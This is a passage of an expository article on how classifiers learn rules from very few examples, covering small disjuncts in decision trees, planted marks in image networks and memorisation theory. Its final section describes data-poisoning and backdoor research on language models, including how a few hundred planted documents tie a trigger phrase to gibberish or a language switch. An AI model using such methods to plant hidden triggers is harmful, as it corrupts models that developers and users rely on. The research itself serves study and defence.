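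One of the datasets, Vote, contains 435 congressional voting records. Its tree had 50 leaves, and 45 of them had a size below ten. In an average run, these 45 leaves classified 9.5 of the 43.5 held-out cases and got 2.4 of them wrong, an error rate of 25%. The other five leaves had an error rate of about 2%, and the largest made no errors at all. Three quarters of the errors in the small leaves came from leaves of size one or zero. (C4.5 opens a branch for every possible value of a feature, so some leaves contain no training cases.)

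Weiss and Hirsh compared the datasets by drawing a curve for each one. They started with the smallest leaves and gradually added larger ones. At each step, they plotted the share of all correctly classified test cases covered so far on the horizontal axis and the share of all errors covered so far on the vertical axis. If leaf size made no difference to the error rate, the curve would follow the diagonal. When errors fall mainly in small leaves, the curve rises steeply and then flattens.

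Error concentration is the percentage of the area above the diagonal that lies under the curve. It is 100 if the smallest leaves contain all the errors and no correctly classified cases, and 0 if the curve follows the diagonal. A negative value means that the larger leaves contain a disproportionate share of the errors.

In the Vote dataset, leaves of size four or less account for 5.1% of the correct cases and 73% of the errors. If the curve consisted of straight lines from this point to the two ends of the diagonal, the error concentration would be 73 − 5.1, or about 68. The full curve is higher and gives a value of 84.8. The smallest leaves that cover 20% of the correct cases contain over 90% of the errors.

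About three in four predictions from these leaves are right, even though the leaves account for 90% of the errors. In an average run, 20% of the correct cases is about eight cases, and 90% of the errors is just under three. Among leaves with a size of four or less, about half of the predictions are right.

The 30 datasets varied widely. The table shows five of them, including two about credit applications. Its fourth column gives the share of errors that came from the smallest leaves that together cover 10% of the correct cases.

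| Dataset | Cases | Error rate | Errors in smallest leaves | Error concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgame) | 3,196 | 0.3% | 75.0% | 87.4 |
| vote | 435 | 6.9% | 73.0% | 84.8 |
| crx (credit) | 690 | 19.0% | 32.4% | 50.2 |
| german (credit) | 1,000 | 31.7% | 17.8% | 35.6 |
| market2 | 11,000 | 46.3% | 10.3% | 4.0 |

The average error concentration was 47.1. Accuracy predicted it, though dataset size did not. Every dataset with an error rate below 10% had a value above 50. These datasets contain very general patterns that a tree learns almost perfectly, so few errors occur outside the small leaves. An accurate tree can therefore still have very unreliable small leaves.

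Weiss and Hirsh repeated the experiment with RIPPER, a rule learner, and the same ten datasets had the highest error concentration. They concluded that error concentration depends mainly on the data, especially the number of rare cases, and less on the choice of algorithm.

### What pruning achieves

Pruning is the most common remedy for small disjuncts. In a simple version called reduced error pruning, the developer sets some cases aside before training and then runs them through the finished decision tree. The algorithm works up from the bottom of the tree, replacing a branch with a single leaf whenever the leaf would make no more errors on those cases than the branch.

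Many small branches receive no cases from the pruning set. Such a branch and the leaf that would replace it then both make zero errors, so reduced error pruning always deletes the branch. In *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, Elomaa and Kääriäinen point out that the branch could be an accident of the training data, but that it also has support from a training set that is usually larger than the pruning set.

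C4.5 and RIPPER have their own pruning methods. Weiss, in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, reports the effect of both on the same 30 datasets:

| Average over 30 datasets | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| C4.5, error rate | 18.4% | 17.5% |
| C4.5, error concentration | 47.1 | 33.5 |
| RIPPER, error rate | 19.0% | 16.9% |
| RIPPER, error concentration | 44.5 | 20.6 |

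In the Vote tree, pruning left only seven of the 45 small leaves and lowered the error rate from 6.9% to 5.3%. But in datasets where error concentration was low before pruning, pruning C4.5's trees tended to increase the error rate.

Weiss also calculated that C4.5's average error rate would fall from 18.4% to 15.2% if the smallest leaves, which together cover 10% of the training cases, were as accurate as the others. Pruning achieved 0.9 points of that 3.2-point improvement. Nobody knows whether the rest is attainable, since some rare cases may be impossible to learn from so few examples.

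Pruning can increase errors when a model does not have to decide every case. For example, a lender might use only the rules that cover the most cases and refer all other applicants to a loan officer. When Weiss kept just the largest leaves covering half of the training cases, the average error rate was 11.4% without pruning and 12.9% with it. The deleted leaves had kept unusual cases out of the large ones. Pruning improved accuracy only when the rules in use covered more than about 80% of the training cases.

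### More data and wrong labels

Training C4.5 on nine times as much data reduced its average error rate from 23.4% to 18.4% but raised its average error concentration from 34.7 to 47.1. Error concentration rose in 27 of the 30 datasets. According to Weiss, this happened because extra data make the large leaves more accurate and also introduce rare cases, which form new small leaves.

A fixed cut-off for "small" is therefore misleading. In one dataset, Weiss and Hirsh found that the smallest leaves had much lower error rates in trees trained on 90% of the data than leaves of the same size in trees trained on 10%. They suggest setting the cut-off separately for each dataset, at the point where its curve flattens. For Vote, that would be between 4 and 16 cases.

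Wrong labels also create small disjuncts. If one case in a large, uniform group has the wrong label, an unpruned tree keeps splitting until that case has a leaf of its own. Weiss and Hirsh (1998), in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, tested this by giving a random share of cases the wrong label. They used a chess dataset and a breast cancer dataset, with 200 training cases in each run. In the chess data, 10% wrong labels tripled the share of cases covered by rules with a size of 100 or less. (This experiment measured size in test cases, of which there were about 3,000.)

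At moderate noise, small disjuncts (rules that cover few cases) produced an even larger share of the errors. At 30% noise, their share was roughly proportional to the number of cases they covered, because the large rules had become unreliable too.

The later study of 30 datasets found that noise affected some models much more than others. In the datasets with low error rates, replacing 10% of the labels at random shrank the average rule size to one ninth of its original value. In two datasets with low error concentration, replacing half of the labels raised the error rate by less than one percentage point. Weiss found that pruning removed almost all the extra leaves that noise had created, so pruning is a better remedy for random labelling errors than for small disjuncts in general.

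### Rules that predict the less common outcome

Two rules that cover the same number of cases can differ greatly in reliability. The lender approves 80% of applicants, so a meaningless rule is right 80% of the time if it predicts approval but only 20% of the time if it predicts rejection. The Laplace estimate does not account for this difference and gives an error rate of 17% both for four rejections out of four and for four approvals out of four.

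Quinlan (1991), in *Improved Estimates for the Accuracy of Small Disjuncts*, proposed a correction based on similar training cases. A rule's context consists of all the training cases that fail at most one of its conditions. If *C* is the share of these cases whose outcome differs from the rule's prediction, the estimated error rate is

(*b* + *w* × *C*)/(*a* + *b* + *w*), where *w* = 1/(1 − *C*).

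When *C* is 0.5, the weight *w* is 2 and the formula is the same as the Laplace estimate.

The rule about District 417 has only one condition, so its context is the whole dataset. The lender approved 80% of those applications, so *C* is 0.8, *w* is 5, and the estimated error rate is 4/9, or 44%. For a rule based on four approvals, *C* is 0.2 and the estimate is about 5%. If both patterns arose by chance, the true error rates are 80% and 20%. The correction therefore improves the estimate for the rejection rule but worsens the estimate for the approval rule.

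Quinlan's experiments showed a similar imbalance. He trained decision trees 1,000 times on each of six datasets and compared the estimated and actual error rates of rules that covered up to ten cases. In a thyroid dataset where 6% of cases belonged to the rarer class, the average gap for rules predicting that class fell from 42.2 percentage points to 21.1. For rules predicting the common class, it rose from 21.4 to 24.4. In a credit dataset with nearly balanced classes, both gaps shrank by about five points. Quinlan acknowledged that he had no theoretical justification for the choice of weight.

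Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, measured how much the less common outcome suffers across 26 datasets. On average, a leaf that predicted the minority class covered 8.8 training cases, compared with 27.4 for the majority class. Their results include two kinds of error rate:

| Average error rate | Minority class | Majority class |
|---|---|---|
| Among predictions of that class | 33.9% | 13.8% |
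| Among test cases that belong to that class | 41.4% | 10.1% |

If rejection is the minority class, the top row shows how often a predicted rejection is wrong, which is the figure that matters to a rejected applicant. The bottom row shows how often the model approves an applicant who should be rejected. The minority class had the higher error rate among test cases in all 26 datasets.

Small disjuncts explain only part of this gap. Even random predictions would be wrong more often for a rare class, because fewer test cases belong to it. A model built to maximise accuracy also tends to predict the common class when the evidence is weak. Class imbalance, in turn, helps concentrate errors in small disjuncts. When Weiss balanced the two classes in these datasets, error concentration fell from 49.6 to 39.6. Errors still occurred mainly in small leaves, so class imbalance was not the only cause.

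### Telling rare cases from noise

Some small disjuncts describe real exceptions. In a study of telephone faults, summarized by Fordham University, Danyluk and Provost found that small disjuncts had a high error rate but were necessary for high accuracy. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* reached a similar conclusion with a method that classifies each new case by its most similar training cases. Even unusual training cases contributed to correct decisions more often than to errors. According to the paper, this does not prove that removing them would be harmful.

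More recently, *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) found that the best accuracy required high-quality rules for common cases and large numbers of lower-quality, low-coverage rules for rare ones.

No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats these measurements with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, or with modern neural networks for tabular data. The error rates above come from single trees and rule sets and may not apply to these models. A new study would also need another definition of size, since these models do not base a prediction on a single rule. Weiss describes one possible substitute from a 1997 study of word pronunciation. That study ranked a case's neighbours by similarity and counted how many shared its label before the first one that did not.

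Several researchers have tried treating small disjuncts separately. Ting used C4.5 to classify cases in large leaves and the most similar training case to classify those in small ones. The results looked promising, but Ting reported them only for the best cut-off for "small" and chose that cut-off using the test data, which is another example of the multiple comparisons problem. Weiss concludes that such efforts have brought marginal improvements at best.

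A real exception and an accident can leave identical records. Suppose there is a genuine reason to reject everyone in some of the lender's 1,000 districts, and each applicant elsewhere has a 20% chance of rejection. If one district in 100 has such a reason, the lender should expect ten genuine all-rejected districts and about 1.6 accidental ones, so a rule based on four rejections out of four would be right about the district 86% of the time. If only one district in 10,000 has such a reason, the figure drops to about 6%. The rule's coverage and confidence are the same in both situations, so the lender needs outside knowledge about how common real exceptions are to judge the rule.

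Noise can also hide a real exception. Suppose 1,000 ordinary applicants were approved and five applicants with a rare problem were rejected. If clerks wrongly record the problem for 1% of the ordinary applicants, the records will show ten approvals and five rejections among people who appear to have it, so the model would learn to approve them. Weiss found this effect in artificial data, where errors in the features made so many common cases look like rare ones that they outnumbered the real rare cases.

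Systematic errors are harder to detect than random ones. When Danyluk and Provost trained models on noisy telephone data, the models failed, and the researchers suspected that faulty measurements had produced consistent patterns. As with the mislabelled seedlings, more data from the same source would only confirm such patterns.

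## A mark added to a few training images

Weiss and Hirsh could sort the leaves of a decision tree by coverage, but a neural network has no separate rules to sort. Yang and colleagues instead planted a rule by adding the same mark to a few training images of one class. They then trained a network and measured how much the mark changed its predictions for new images. When the mark was strong, one to three marked images among 50,000 or more had a clear effect.

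### The planted rule

The team used three standard collections of small images, each with ten classes. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Fashion has 60,000 of clothing, and CIFAR10 has 50,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. In each experiment, they chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added the mark to a random selection of its images. They marked from 0 to 5,000 images in MNIST and Fashion, and from 0 to 1,000 in CIFAR10.

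The labels stay correct, because a zero with a mark is still a zero. No other class has the mark, so the rule "if the image has this mark, predict zero" has a confidence of 100%. The researchers choose the rule's coverage.

The researchers tried seven marks. Three were patterns that changed only a few pixels. Another three were random noise of different strengths, spread over the whole image. They generated each noise pattern once and reused it, so every image with that mark had the same noise. The seventh mark resembled the digit one. For each combination of mark and number, they trained five networks with different random seeds, which control the random steps in training.

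### The spurious score

To measure what a network had learned, they showed it each test image twice, without the mark and with it. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the network assigns to the target class for image *x*, and let *x*′ be the same image with the mark. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) > *ε*.

The threshold *ε* is one divided by the number of classes, so it is 0.1 here. Suppose the target class is zero and there are only five test images:

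| Test image | Probability of "zero" without the mark | Probability of "zero" with the mark | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seven | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| A three | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| A six | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| A one | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A zero | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The probability rises by more than 0.1 for two of the five images, so the spurious score is 40%. Only the six is certain to change class. The network may still classify the seven correctly, so the score can detect a learned rule before the rule causes any errors. An image with a starting probability above 0.9 can never count toward the score, which excludes most real zeros.

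A strong mark can also disturb a network trained without marked images, so the score for such networks is the baseline.

### What the networks learned

Yang and colleagues examined six cases, with two target classes in each of three datasets. With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly in all six when the number of marked images increased from zero to three. In some cases, a single marked image among 60,000 was enough.

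The noise patterns generally produced higher scores than the small patterns. The researchers suggest that networks learn dispersed patterns more easily, but the noise patterns also changed the images more. On CIFAR10, the average change (the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values) was 23.2 for the strongest noise pattern and 0.84 for the faintest small one. Even the weakest noise pattern changed the images more than any small pattern did. Across the seven marks, the correlation between the size of the change and the average score was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of spreading a mark out from the effect of making it stronger.

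Networks learned the mark that resembled a one, although it overlapped with the digit. They also learned marks on CIFAR10, even though the training procedure randomly shifted and mirrored each image, which kept changing the mark's position.

With fewer than 100 marked images, only the simplest type of network, the multilayer perceptron, learned one of the small patterns. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns across an image, needed somewhat more, and the larger networks used on CIFAR10 did not learn it. More parameters did not make a network more vulnerable. The measurements suggest that vulnerable networks react less strongly to a few pixels, the opposite of what the team suspected. With half of the non-zero pixels removed, the perceptrons still gave the correct digit an average probability of about 0.9, higher than the less vulnerable convolutional networks did.

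Across all the networks in the main experiment, accuracy on unmarked test images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST, 85.9% and 90.3% on Fashion, and 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR10. To measure the harm, the researchers added the mark to every test image outside the target class. Even networks trained without the mark were less accurate on these images, and accuracy dropped further once the training set included around 10 to 100 marked images. So one to three marked training images can shift a network's probabilities, but changing many of its decisions usually takes more.

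A rule based on a few cases can also reveal that those cases were in the training data. The team trained a second model to guess, from a network's output, whether an image had been used in training. When few images were marked, the second model was generally better at this for marked images than for others. Someone who suspects that a dataset contains a particular unusual image could use this method to check.

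### Photographs taken in autumn

The marks so far were artificial, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with NICO++, a collection of about 56,000 photographs. Each photograph has two labels, one for the object (sixty classes, such as airplane) and one for the context (six, such as autumn, grass or dim light). They removed every training photograph with a given context, then put back a few that all showed the same class of object, the target class. If the only autumn photographs show airplanes, a network may learn to predict "airplane" for any autumn scene. They then tested the network on photographs of other objects in that context and counted how many it assigned to the target class.

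Ten photographs produced a significant increase in five of nine trials. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, nine independent tests of nonexistent effects would produce about 0.45 significant results on average, so multiple comparisons are an unlikely explanation. In the trials with dim light and grass, 100 photographs, which the paper puts at under 0.2% of the training data, were enough in every case. Two of the three classes tested with dim light needed only ten, and bicycles on grass needed twenty.

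These results are closer to what happens with ordinary data because autumn looks different in every photograph. But the researchers still had to remove all the exceptions to make the correlation perfect. The network was also pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, so it probably already had features for leaves and grass and only had to connect them to a class.

### The jump near zero

Yang and colleagues also mathematically analyzed linear regression, a much simpler learner that adds up weighted features. Their toy model has two classes, with values −1 and +1. Each case has a core feature, which differs between the classes but also varies randomly, and a separate feature that records the mark. A share *γ* of the positive cases has the mark, and none of the negative cases do.

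When *γ* is small, solving their equations shows that adding the mark to a new case raises the prediction by about

(*γ*/2) × (*S*/*V*) × *N*/(*N* + *C*).

*S* is the squared strength of the mark, and *V* is the variance of the random noise in the mark feature. *C* is the squared strength of the core feature, and *N* is the variance of its noise. (The formula printed in the paper's theorem has the strength of the mark in two places where the equations require the strength of the core feature.)

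The ratio *S*/*V* is a signal-to-noise ratio. If it is 1,000, even a share of one in a thousand has a noticeable effect. The table uses the exact solution, with *S* = 5, *C* = 1 and *N* = 0.5:

| Share of the class with the mark | Rise with a noisy mark (*V* = 0.1) | Rise with a nearly constant mark (*V* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.32 |
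| 10% | 0.25 | 0.36 |

With the nearly constant mark, most of the rise occurs before the share reaches 0.1%, which would be about six images of an MNIST digit. Increasing the share a hundredfold adds only another 0.12. The researchers call this a phase transition at zero, though the curve is steep but continuous as long as there is any noise.

Without noise, the mark feature is exactly zero in every unmarked case, so a large weight on it does not change the predictions for those cases. The regression can use it to reduce the remaining error on the marked cases, however few there are. The prediction therefore does jump, and with these numbers any non-zero share of marked cases raises it by at least a third.

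Because of the last factor, *N*/(*N* + *C*), the mark matters more when the core feature is noisy. If the core feature already predicts the class almost perfectly, the mark can reduce the error only slightly.

The toy model assumes unlimited data, so even a 0.01% share contains an unlimited number of marked cases. The model therefore explains why a small share matters but not why a single image does. The researchers do not claim that the analysis carries over to neural networks.

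### Penalties and noise

In the toy model, a possible remedy is weight decay, or L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. A penalty of *λ* increases both *V* and *N* in the formula by *λ*. This affects a nearly constant mark, whose *V* is tiny, much more than the core feature. With *V* = 0.001 and 0.1% of the class marked, a penalty of 0.1 cuts the effect of the mark from 0.24 to about 0.01, while the weight of the core feature only falls from 0.67 to 0.62.

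Another option is to add fresh random noise to every training image, which also increases *V* and *N*. In the toy model, this reduced the effect of the mark but made predictions less accurate for images both with and without it.

In the neural networks, both methods lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on marked images when used at a suitable strength, with little loss of accuracy on unmarked ones. Neither removed the learned rule completely. Yang and colleagues could see which strength worked because they knew the mark and could add it to test images. A developer who doesn't know what to look for would have to guess the strength.

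Gradient clipping, which limits how far a single training step can change the weights, could not reduce the effect without reducing accuracy. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, made little difference.

Trying to remove the marked images' influence after training left the spurious scores about the same. The team tested two methods for making a network "forget" particular cases without retraining it from scratch. One continued training for another 70 passes through the data without the marked images. The other estimated how the weights would have differed without those images and adjusted them accordingly. A lender who deleted the four applicants from District 417 and then briefly continued training might therefore still have a model that rejects people from that district.

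### Why rebalancing does not fit

The best-known remedies for widespread spurious correlations give more weight in training to rare groups, such as waterbirds on land. One of them, GroupDRO, trains the network to reduce its loss on the group where it does worst. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports 86.5% accuracy on the worst waterbird group with GroupDRO, compared with 72.6% with ordinary training.

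With three marked zeros, this approach fails for several reasons:

- As with politicians on pink backgrounds, nobody is likely to define the groups in advance.
- The group that would correct the rule, other digits with the mark, is empty. No weight can make up for missing cases.
- Giving more weight to the group that does exist, marked zeros, would strengthen the rule.
- Reducing all the groups to the same size would leave three images in each.

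Some methods try to find the groups automatically. They train a first network with a strong penalty and assume that it will quickly get the cases with the spurious feature right and the exceptions wrong. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, show that this assumption fails when the spurious feature is less dominant. They trained networks to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female, using training data in which only men wore glasses. When 10% of the men wore glasses, accuracy on women with glasses fell sharply. But even when half of the men did, the first network's mistakes didn't reveal which photographs contained glasses.

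### When single cases have to count

Weight decay and input noise work by making a network less sensitive to rare patterns. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that this unavoidably reduces accuracy when the data contain many kinds of rare cases, as when small disjuncts describe real exceptions.

In this argument, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, includes many species photographed from different angles and in different places. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset will contain some of them only once. If a learner can't work out the label of one of these single examples from the rest of the data, it can either ignore the label or fit it, and so probably get similar cases right in future.

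Whether a learner should fit a single example depends on how common the example's subpopulation is. In a dataset of *n* cases, a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/*n* is worth learning, because it will turn up about once in every *n* new cases. A much rarer outlier is not worth learning, although fitting it does little harm. The two kinds cannot be distinguished from a single example, so a learner has to fit the outliers too if it is to learn the useful cases.

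Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training cases. The second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training cases are then the only example of their subpopulation. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/*n* to its expected error rate, where *n* is the number of training cases. This is about five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation, because a subpopulation that appears in the training data at all is probably not among the rarest. In total, a learner that does not fit these cases loses about seven percentage points of accuracy.

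The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a case is the only one of its kind, the learner should fit its label as long as that label is more likely to be right than wrong. If there are many similar cases, the learner can tell from their labels which one is wrong, and fitting the wrong label can do harm.

Feldman measures how much a model memorises a case as the probability that it gets the case right when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. In later experiments, Feldman and Zhang found that the memorised images in several standard datasets were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual images. Removing all the memorised images significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs of similar images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the network much less accurate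 on the test image.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the theoretical results extend to more typical data, and that memorising many errors can reduce accuracy. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

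Bayat and colleagues describe a situation in which memorisation does harm. Suppose 90% of the cows in the training data stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A network first learns to use the background, so it misclassifies the cows on sand and the camels on grass. If it can't memorise these exceptions, it has to learn what the animals look like. If it can, it memorises each exception by its incidental details, the training error drops to zero, and the network keeps the spurious background rule because there are no errors left to correct it.

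Feldman's argument doesn't justify learning the planted mark. An ordinary image of a 0 has a memorisation score near zero, with or without a mark, because the network learns to recognise it from thousands of others. But weight decay does not distinguish useful rare patterns from useless ones. A collection of bird photographs might contain three white blackbirds and three ordinary blackbirds photographed through a scratched lens. Whiteness and the scratch would each predict "blackbird" with a coverage of three and a confidence of 100%. Without the whiteness pattern, the network might mistake the next white blackbird for a dove, but a penalty strong enough to suppress the scratch pattern could suppress both.

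Measuring memorisation does not solve this because, according to the review *SoK* (2023), useful rare cases and useless or mislabelled ones are both likely to have high memorisation scores. Only the useful ones help the model with new cases.

Differential privacy, the most extreme way to suppress rare cases, adds noise during training to guarantee that no single person's data can change the model much. This provably limits what a network can learn from a few marked images. In results that Feldman cites, it reduced accuracy on MNIST from 99.2% to 98%, and on a dataset of photographed house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Accuracy tends to fall more for poorly represented groups. A lender that used differential privacy to avoid a false rule about District 417 might also make worse predictions for applicants with unusual finances.

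### Marks on easy and hard images

In more recent work, Mulchandani and Kim studied which of the marked images teach the rule. They first trained a network on CIFAR10 and recorded its error on each image early in training to measure how hard the image was. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 images from one class, 0.2% of the training data, and trained a new network. To test it, they drew the same line on images from another class.

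The new network misclassified almost none of the test images when the line was on the 100 easiest images, and almost all of them when it was on the 100 hardest. Both cases had the same number of marked images, so coverage alone does not determine whether a network learns a rare rule. With the easy images, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped.

The toy model helps explain this. The model soon learns to classify an easy image from the object, which leaves little error for the line to reduce. With a hard image, the line may be the easiest way to fit the label. In the blackbird example, a scratched photograph of a white blackbird would therefore pose the greatest risk.

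Mulchandani and Kim based a remedy on this result. In the celebrity photographs, they removed the small share of men with glasses who were hardest to classify, and accuracy on women with glasses improved substantially. Removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, made no difference. They then removed the hardest images in each class without checking for glasses, which also worked. Unlike rebalancing, this method doesn't require knowing the spurious feature.

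But Feldman would also expect the hardest images to include the rare cases that a network needs to memorise. Mulchandani and Kim report no significant loss of overall accuracy when they removed only photographs with glasses. As with District 417, however, an overall figure could hide a loss in a very small group. Their method also has to change when the spurious feature is dominant. With waterbirds, the hardest images are mostly the exceptions on the "wrong" background, which the network most needs. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels and removed hard images only from the groups with the usual, misleading background.

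Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing algorithms for discarding training data to save computing time can produce highly biased classifiers. This is another reason for caution about removing data.

Some researchers try to control where a network memorises instead of removing cases. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks fit minority groups by memorising them in certain parts of the model. *FairDropout* (2025) takes a method for locating memorisation that was designed for wrong labels and adapts it to spurious correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) instead uses memorisation to guide changes to the training data.

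### From planted marks to natural ones

A planted mark is especially useful as evidence because the researchers know that it is irrelevant, know exactly which images contain it, and can train an otherwise identical network without it. Planted marks are useful for testing explanation methods for the same reasons.

The rule is unusually easy to learn in these experiments, though. A planted mark is the same in every image, apart from shifts and mirroring, while a scratch, a shadow or a type of background varies. At a share of 0.1% in the toy model, increasing the mark's noise a hundredfold reduced the mark's effect from 0.24 to 0.01. The results for one to three images also come from the strongest noise pattern, which changes the whole image. The small patterns, which look more like a stray label or a speck of dust, generally had weaker effects.

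The tests of harm are also severe, because they put the mark on every test image outside the target class. As with District 417, the damage would be serious only if such images became common later, for example if a hospital bought a new scanner that leaves the mark on every image.

Yang and colleagues added one mark at a time, but real photographs have many incidental features, often rare and sometimes found in only one class. The experiments show that a network can learn a rare feature if it is strong and consistent, but not how many of the rare features in an ordinary dataset a network learns, or how often those features mislead it. All of the experiments used image classifiers, and the team cautions that the results may not apply to other tasks.

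## Associations that language models learn from few documents

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first pretrain it on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, which they measure in tokens (words or parts of words). In experiments, whether models learned an odd association depended much more on the number of documents containing it than on those documents' share of the collection. A few hundred documents can therefore have an effect even among billions of tokens.

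### Planted associations

As with the marked images, researchers can plant an association and measure what the model learns from it. Security researchers call this data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest data poisoning experiment in pretraining, run jointly by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

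The team pretrained models of four sizes. A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters, and each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. Scattered at random through this text were 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a particular phrase to nonsense. A model that learned the link wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced gibberish. The table shows how thinly 250 documents were spread:

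| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the planted documents | Average distance between planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 72 models.

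The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the phrase. A text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 50 equally likely tokens. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size when the training data included 250 planted documents, but no model reliably learned the association from 100.

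The number of planted documents required was only roughly constant across model sizes. In charts published by Anthropic, the effect appeared after about 150 to 250 planted documents in the smallest model, but after just over 100 in the two largest. With 250 documents, the smallest model also ended with the weakest effect.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different association, a phrase that made a model switch from English to German. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of planted examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the share. Each planted example had less effect when many were in the same training step, so the team suspects that the number of steps matters too.

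The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, increasing the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a given number of planted examples. *SilentCall* (2026) also found, in 161 fine-tuning runs, that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data, but its threshold was several times higher than 250.

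The altered Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so they did not reveal the planted association.

Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the risk of poisoning by the number of poisoned documents, not by their percentage of the training data. They argue that larger models are easier to poison, because larger training sets give attackers more places to insert text while the number of documents needed stays about the same. However, the planted associations did not survive the team's own version of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. That test used small models and a simple procedure, and an earlier study had found that planted behaviour could persist in larger models. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the number of documents needed stays about the same for models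 above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour.

### Why more text may not dilute the association

One possible explanation is that nothing in the rest of the text contradicts the association. Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on the text it is currently processing. If a phrase appears only in the planted documents, weakening the association would not reduce errors on any other document. Similarly, a million more loan applications from other districts would contain no evidence against the lender's model's rule about District 417.

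This explanation still needs a direct test. Researchers could keep the number of planted documents fixed and add either unrelated text or text in which normal writing follows the phrase. If the explanation is right, only the second kind should weaken the association much.

Souly and colleagues planted training examples that taught a model to switch to German. When they stopped planting them and continued training on unrelated text, the switch gradually became less frequent. Networks use the same weights for many purposes, so learning one thing can gradually erode another. In the main experiment, planted documents continued to appear until the end of training, which may have offset this erosion.

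Alternatively, two effects may cancel out, because larger models learn from fewer examples but the additional text they receive may dilute the association. The models trained on half and double the usual amount of text test for dilution without changing the model's size. The effect appeared after about the same number of planted documents across this fourfold range, so dilution must be weak. The fine-tuning experiments, which covered a hundredfold range, also suggest this.

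*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) mathematically analyzes a model with a single neuron. Let *π* be the share of training cases that are planted and *α* the strength that the planted signal needs in order to have a given effect. If the model can only reweight fixed features, *α* is proportional to 1/*π*^(1/2). If it can form its own detector for the signal, *α* is proportional to 1/*π*^(1/4).

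The share falls by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model in the table to the largest. The required strength would therefore rise almost fivefold with fixed features but only about twofold with a learned detector. The paper presents this as a mechanism for the near-constant count. However, the mechanism still predicts some dilution, and the paper's formulas, like the toy model for marked images, do not cover training on a limited number of cases.

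An association that contradicts other knowledge seems to be harder to learn. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to match capitals to countries. Starting from scratch, it needed 1.3 times as many tokens to learn shuffled pairs as true ones. After pretraining, it needed 12 times as many. The higher ratio is consistent with prior knowledge making the shuffled pairs harder to learn, but it could also mean that pretraining only made the true pairs easier.

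### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Some correlations occur in training data without anyone planting them. If questions about geography often have one grammatical structure and questions about films another, a model can use the structure to guess what kind of answer to give. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call a frequent sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. For example, "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a verb. They consider a template spuriously predictive of a subject area if it is much more common there than in the dataset as a whole.

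To test whether models rely on such templates, the team built a dataset of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. The facts were of 17 types, such as the country of a place or the author of a book, and each type had its own template. The wording was vague so that it would not reveal the subject. In one template, for example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country.

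The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of openly available models, on these examples. They then changed the wording of the prompts, or used a template from another subject area. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, gave the correct answer this often:

| Wording of the prompt | Usual template | Template from another area |
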